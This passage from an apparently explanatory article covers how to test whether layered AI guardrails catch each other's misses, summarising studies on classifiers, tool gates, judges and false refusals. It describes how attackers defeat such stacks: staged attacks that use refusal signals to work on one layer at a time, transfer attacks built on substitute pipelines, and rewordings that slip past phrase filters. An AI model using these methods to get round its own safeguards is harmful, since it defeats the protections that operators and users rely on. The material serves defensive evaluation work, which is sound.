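The researchers attributed 30 of the 38 task failures with the four-defence stack to the way the defences interacted. Some layers removed or rewrote information that a later layer needed. In the office assistant, for instance, a layer that strips suspicious text from the printing firm's email might also remove the invoice number. A tool gate that compares payments with invoices would then block the payment, even though both layers were working as designed.

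Developers can repair some of these conflicts. Chen and colleagues changed what the layers in the four-defence stack passed to each other, which raised its completed tasks from 5% to 35%, and still no injections succeeded in the fixed tests. They turned such repairs into general rules. A coding agent applied the rules to six other stacks, and task completion rose from 85.4% to 100%. So part of the drop in task completion from adding layers comes from combining them badly, although 35% would still be too low for most offices.

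### Hiding which layer refused

A stack gives an attacker unnecessary help if its refusals reveal which layer made them. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with an input classifier and an output classifier. It stopped every ordinary attack on one set of very harmful requests, but an attack that targeted its parts in stages succeeded on 71% of those requests.

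An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a prompt can work on the layers one at a time. Similarly, a lock with two dials of 100 positions each has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks when the first dial is right, a thief can solve each dial separately and needs at most 200 tries. A message that the output filter blocked an answer is like the click, because the attacker learns from it that the prompt got past every layer before that filter.

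McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look the same whether they come from a classifier or the model itself. Response times can also reveal which layer refused, since a request blocked at the first check normally gets a faster response. They therefore suggest running the remaining checks even after one has blocked the request, which adds little computation if the stack blocks few requests. Developers can still record which layer refused in their own logs to investigate false refusals.

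Hiding the layer makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a substitute pipeline and then used it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests. To save time, they chose the best versions of the attack by trying them on the target's separate parts. They therefore advise companies to restrict access to their safeguard models and avoid releasing close copies. Training a safeguard on private data may also help, because it makes the safeguard less like anything an attacker can practise on.

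### Weak layering or weak layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results could mean that layering adds little protection, or that these particular layers were weak. The first reading has some support, since none of their pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, and six additional safeguards made no measurable difference to the guard model's results.

The second reading explains more of the data. Four of the seven safeguards returned the unprotected model's answer to nearly every adapted prompt, so they could catch almost none of each other's misses, however differently they worked. The first version of the paper describes the stack as a measuring instrument, not a recommended design, and the researchers included similar layers on purpose. The guard model let through so little of the first attack that other layers had almost no room to improve on it. The second attack left more room for improvement,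 but the results for assembled stacks come from the first.

A developer whose layers have passed fixed tests may have a stack as weak as this one without knowing it. Several of these safeguards came from published research that reported good results against the attacks of its time, and their weakness appeared only when someone adapted an attack to them.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which compared 15 defences and 19 attacks, gives more support for layering. No single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations of input checks, changes to the prompt and output checks greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on unprotected models and limited each to single messages and a fixed number of queries, so the results apply mainly to attackers who have not studied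 the particular stack. Many real attackers probably have not, including those in the logs that Cisco Talos analysed.

None of this work tests a competent rule layer combined with an LLM judge, the combination that looked most promising on fixed cases, against an attacker trying to defeat both. Alotaibi and Ahmed's models only answered questions and had no tools, so there were no actions for a rule layer to restrict.

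## How to test whether layers catch each other's misses

The basic test is to give both layers the same attacks and count how many both miss. Most of the work is choosing the attacks and checking that each catch would have prevented harm in real use.

### List the harms and where each can be seen

Developers should start with what could go wrong in the application, before considering the layers they already have. For the office assistant, the list might begin like this:

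| Harm | Where the evidence appears | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The contracts folder goes to a stranger | Recipient and attachments of the proposed email | Tool gate |
| The assistant repeats a false price from a supplier's email | The email it retrieved | Check on retrieved material |
| A summary includes a driver's bank details | The answer | Output filter |
| A script sends files out directly | The network connection | Network block |
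| A user gets dangerous instructions | The prompt and the answer | Input classifier, output filter |

A harm with no control in the last column needs a new control, and testing the existing ones won't help. Every harm on the list needs its own test attacks. Otherwise a stack could score well just because most of the attacks were of a kind it handles.

The next step is to confirm that each action reaches its control. A developer can have the assistant email a harmless file to a test address and then look for the call in the tool gate's log. If the email arrives but the call isn't in the log, the email bypassed the gate. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to make this comparison systematically. Two controls that both receive an action may still apply the same rule differently. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests for this by enforcing one policy at four positions and comparing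 the decisions.

### Give every layer the same cases

In normal operation, an attack that the first layer blocks never reaches the second, so nobody learns whether the second would have caught it. To test this, developers should switch blocking off and have each layer record what it would have done before passing the attack to the next layer. Harmful actions will then go ahead, so the test needs dummy tools and test accounts.

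Testers should run the model once per attack, save the prompt, retrieved text, tool calls and answer, and give every layer that saved copy. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts on a model set to choose the most likely token each time, and 6.3% of the answers still differed from the originals. If each layer judged a fresh answer, some disagreements between layers would come from differences in the answers. A layer that rewrites the prompt is an exception because the model has to answer the new version.

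Developers should also run the same attacks on the application without any guardrails, because some attacks that a layer blocks might have failed anyway, as in the tests on Llama 2. For each layer, they need to count how many attacks it blocked and how many of those would otherwise have caused harm.

*NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated control rooms, has a useful format for recording verdicts. Each of its ten optional guardrail layers logs whether it allowed, modified or blocked something, and why. "Modified" needs its own category because a layer may prevent harm by removing a password from an answer without blocking the answer.

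### Decide what counts as a catch

Counting referrals to a person as catches can change a test's conclusions. In Yang's study of rules and judges, it reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5, the judge that made the most referrals. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses. It was far more accurate than the other judges under the first count but close to the best of them under the second.

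Yang recommends reporting both counts when a layer refers many cases. Which count fits an application depends on what happens after a referral. If nobody reviews the case and the action eventually goes ahead, the stack has missed the attack. If a person reviews the case, their decisions need testing too.

A hosted model can also change during a test. An older version of Claude Opus answered 50 of Yang's batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of the change was the version name attached to the response. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so what looked like a difference between collections could have been a difference between models. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most batches, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions to analyse. Yang therefore used all 560 and also reported the two versions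 separately.

The test record should include the model version, the instructions, the number of cases per request, and the threshold of any layer that returns a score. In two of Yang's test runs, what was recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions in one run and 6 in the other. The instructions and the number of cases per request had changed between the runs.

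Test cases can also contain clues to the correct answer. The main tests withheld the case descriptions. When Yang let a DeepSeek judge read them, its misses on one collection fell from seven to zero, counting referrals as misses. A file name such as "attack_17" could have the same effect.

Grading can also introduce errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether each answer was harmful. When it graded the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed 4.7% of the time, so two layers that let through identical answers could get different results. To prevent this, the researchers had the model grade each distinct answer five times and applied the majority verdict to every copy.

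The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader judged 167 of those harmful, so treating refusals as failed attacks would have made the layers look safer than they were. On samples that the first grader had labelled, the two graders agreed only 78% to 87% of the time. Developers should have a person read some of the answers, especially those the graders disagree on. Attacks on tools are often easier to grade, because the tester can check whether a test file reached a test address.

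### An example with 200 attacks

Suppose the office assistant's current input classifier misses 40 of 200 test attacks. The company can afford one more layer and is choosing between a second classifier and a tool rule. Either could block an attack by itself.

| Candidate | Misses alone | Catches among the 40 | Missed by both layers | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | 30 (15%) | 14 | 26 (13%) | 6 |
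| Tool rule | 90 (45%) | 26 | 14 (7%) | 18 |

The tool rule misses three times as many attacks as the second classifier, but it is the better addition because it shares fewer misses with the present classifier. Adding the tool rule would leave 14 attacks that get past both layers, compared with 26 for the second classifier. Those 26 are most of the second classifier's 30 misses (φ = 0.70), whereas the tool rule's misses overlap with the present classifier's slightly less than chance would predict (φ = −0.10). The tool rule's other 76 misses do no harm as long as the present classifier keeps catching them.

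The company can't tell from these totals how many attacks would get through if it installed both candidates. The 14 attacks that the second classifier catches might all be among the 26 that the tool rule catches, in which case the second classifier would add nothing to the other two layers. Or the two sets might not overlap, in which case the three layers together would catch every attack. To find out, the company needs to know which attacks each layer catches.

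How sure the company can be of its choice also depends on which attacks each layer catches. If the tool rule catches everything the second classifier does and 12 more, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two catch entirely different attacks, equally good layers would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

The choice also depends on the mix of attacks. If most real attackers wanted dangerous instructions instead of the company's files, the tool rule would catch little. The company should therefore make the same table for each harm on its list.

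### Measure a later layer on what the earlier ones missed

An output check can get credit for stopping attacks that the input check would have stopped anyway. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *GuardrailAgent* when they tested their own two-part system. The input check compares prompts with stored jailbreaks and summaries of published attack methods, and the output check compares answers with stored examples of harmful ones.

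Researchers started with jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safety training. They measured how many of these the input check missed, and then how many of the missed jailbreaks the output check caught.

| System | Missed by the input check | Share of those caught by the output check | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
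| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

GuardrailAgent's output check caught 15.9% of the 13.7% of attacks that remained, or about 2.2% of all attacks. A developer who saw only the overall figure of 88.5% could not tell how little this check added. With the separate figure, the developer can weigh that 2.2% against the delay, which averaged 3.6 seconds per request.

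The 15.9% applies to the output check only when it runs behind this input check, which had already removed the attacks that were easiest for it to catch. Another system, AutoDefense, checks only outputs and caught 47.3%, but it was tested on all the attacks. A fair comparison would put AutoDefense behind the same input check, which Chang and colleagues did not do.

The input check may also do worse on unfamiliar attacks. Some of its stored jailbreaks came from a public collection that also supplied test attacks, and its stored summaries covered several of the other methods in the test. Developers should keep their test attacks out of any data that a layer learns from or searches.

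### Zero joint misses can still mean a rate near 3%

Joint misses are rare in a good stack, so a small test may not find any. In one of Yang's three collections, the rule layer and each judge had no joint misses on 129 harmful actions. If the true joint miss rate is q, and the actions are a random sample of separate cases, the chance of finding none is

(1 − q)¹²⁹.

When q is 2.8%, this chance is about 2.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from zero to 2.8%, so the collection is compatible with both a stack that never fails and one that lets through about 1 harmful action in 36.

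Only eight of the 129 actions provide evidence about overlap, because the rule layer missed only those eight. Each judge caught all eight, but a judge that normally missed a fifth of such actions would still catch all eight about 17% of the time.

To get the upper limit down to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,700 separate attacks with no joint misses. Rewordings of one attack would not count as separate attacks, because a layer that misses one version will often miss the others. Few teams can collect that many, so most should report the interval along with the number of joint misses. For the tool rule in the example, 14 joint misses in 200 attacks give an interval of roughly 4% to 11%.

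### Add and remove layers one at a time

Developers should next test each layer alone, and then the full stack with each layer removed in turn. They need both tests because layers can overlap. If two classifiers catch the same attacks, the stack still blocks those attacks when either one is removed, and a developer might conclude that neither is needed. Testing each alone would show that the stack needs one of them.

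"Removing" a layer can mean different things. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined 19 layered defences and found that 16 of the papers describing them measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating it. Switching off one stage of a layered gateway changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. For example, if a judge is deleted from a cascade, the software might allow or block all the cases that judge would have decided. The paper recommends a second test that replaces the stage with a constant answer. For a guardrail, the most informative constant is "allow", because it shows what gets through when that layer blocks nothing.

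A layer may also receive nothing to catch during the test. *MutMem* (2026) describes defences against false information planted in an agent's memory. Without them, the agent retrieved planted material for 94 of 100 targets. The first defence removed all of it, so the last had nothing to withhold, and the paper does not estimate that last defence's effect. To measure such a layer, a developer has to switch off the earlier ones.

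Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used tests of this kind to find out which defences stopped which attacks. The targets were four small programs that imitated chatbots:

- One had no defences.
- One had a phrase filter with eight patterns for known jailbreaks and similar requests.
- One had usage limits: a maximum answer length, a single permitted model and at most five requests a second.
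- One had both of these, plus a login for its list of tools and a filter that removed passwords and personal data.

An automated scanner sent each target the same 17 test attacks, called probes. The table counts the vulnerable responses the scanner found. One probe could produce several because it was tried at more than one address.

| Threat | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | Full stack |
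|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The phrase filter stopped the jailbreaks and protected the system prompt, as intended. Only the full stack protected the tools, because it was the only target that required a login.

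The usage limits also appeared to stop the disclosure of sensitive information, although they don't inspect text. The scanner exceeded the limit of five requests a second, and the target rejected the rest before they could reveal anything. Maiorano warns that a company could later raise the limit for heavy users and reopen the leak without realising it. The zeros for jailbreaks and the system prompt in the same column have the same cause, so an attacker who sent requests more slowly could have got past the usage limits with three of the five threats. Logging why each request failed would have made this obvious.

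The programs returned fixed or echoed text, which limits what the results mean for real applications. All ten repetitions gave identical counts, so they don't show how much a real model's answers would vary. The test shows which piece of software stopped a probe, but not whether a real model would have given a harmful answer. Maiorano also never removed just one layer from the full stack, so the table can't show whether any layer was redundant.

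### Reword the attacks

A layer that catches a test attack may be matching only its wording. In a second experiment, Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each of 60 prompts in five ways. The phrase filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks but only 5% of the reworded ones. It blocked 25% of the original attempts to extract the system prompt and none of the reworded ones.

The 25-point fall is based on very few cases, because the filter had blocked only two of the eight original prompts. More strikingly, the filter stopped every jailbreak in the 17-probe test but only 4 of 20 in this larger set, before anyone reworded them.

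In this experiment, the usage limits at first seemed to block at least 98% of the prompts, again because the test was sending requests too fast. When Maiorano slowed the test down, they blocked none. An early version of the scoring also counted any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, but one of the programs used those words in its ordinary replies.

Maiorano then put the full stack's defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got the same block rates as with the phrase filter alone. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's own safety training added nothing measurable in this test. But the corrected scoring recognised only one fixed refusal phrase and certain error codes, so it would have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. Reading a sample of the replies would have shown how often this happened.

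Rewording can also ruin an attack. Chang and colleagues replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms to make them look less like the stored examples. Of the reworded prompts, 3.3% got past the whole input check and 1.4% produced a harmful answer, compared with 6.9% and 4.9% of the original prompts. A developer who looked only at the reworded prompts might think the guardrail had resisted a stronger attack, when many of the prompts had probably stopped working. Running them without guardrails would show whether they still worked.

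For tool calls, developers should change the form of the action as well as the words. They should do this for harmless actions too, because the form can affect how often a guard raises a false alarm. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* describes a study, *ToolRosetta*, that presented the same actions as program code and as shell commands. On one benchmark, four of five specialised guards had false-alarm rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for the shell commands.

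### Attack the assembled stack and measure false refusals

Testers should then attack the complete stack with blocking switched on, because testing the layers separately can't show how they will perform together. They should know how the defences work and be free to change their attacks after each attempt. The developer should record how many attempts and hours each successful attack took, and the total if none succeeded, because finding no successful attack in an afternoon is weak evidence that the stack is secure. The developer can add successful attacks to the fixed test set, but should leave some out when making repairs and use those to check that each repair also stops attacks it wasn't based on.

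The developer should also test the complete stack on ordinary traffic, because layers can together cause refusals that none would cause alone. For the office assistant, this traffic would be a sample of real requests, emails and tool calls, with private details removed. The developer should use a different sample to set the thresholds, or the measured rate of false refusals will probably be lower than the true rate.

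Invented requests are a poor substitute for real ones. Chang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on 1,000 harmless prompts, but ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and real users' requests are more varied. The mistakes they describe are still informative. GuardrailAgent flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled a travel-planning prompt in a public collection of jailbreaks. That stored prompt also looks harmless, so the fault lay in the list of known attacks.

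Testers should separately count false alarms on harmless text that looks like an attack. Akinrele and Gowda tested Protect AI's v2 detector on 339 real injections and 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, it caught only 0.3% of the injections. On a more conventional set of injections and harmless prompts, it caught more injections than Akinrele and Gowda's own leading detectors at the same false-alarm rate. A company whose employees often write about computer security should give the first result more weight.
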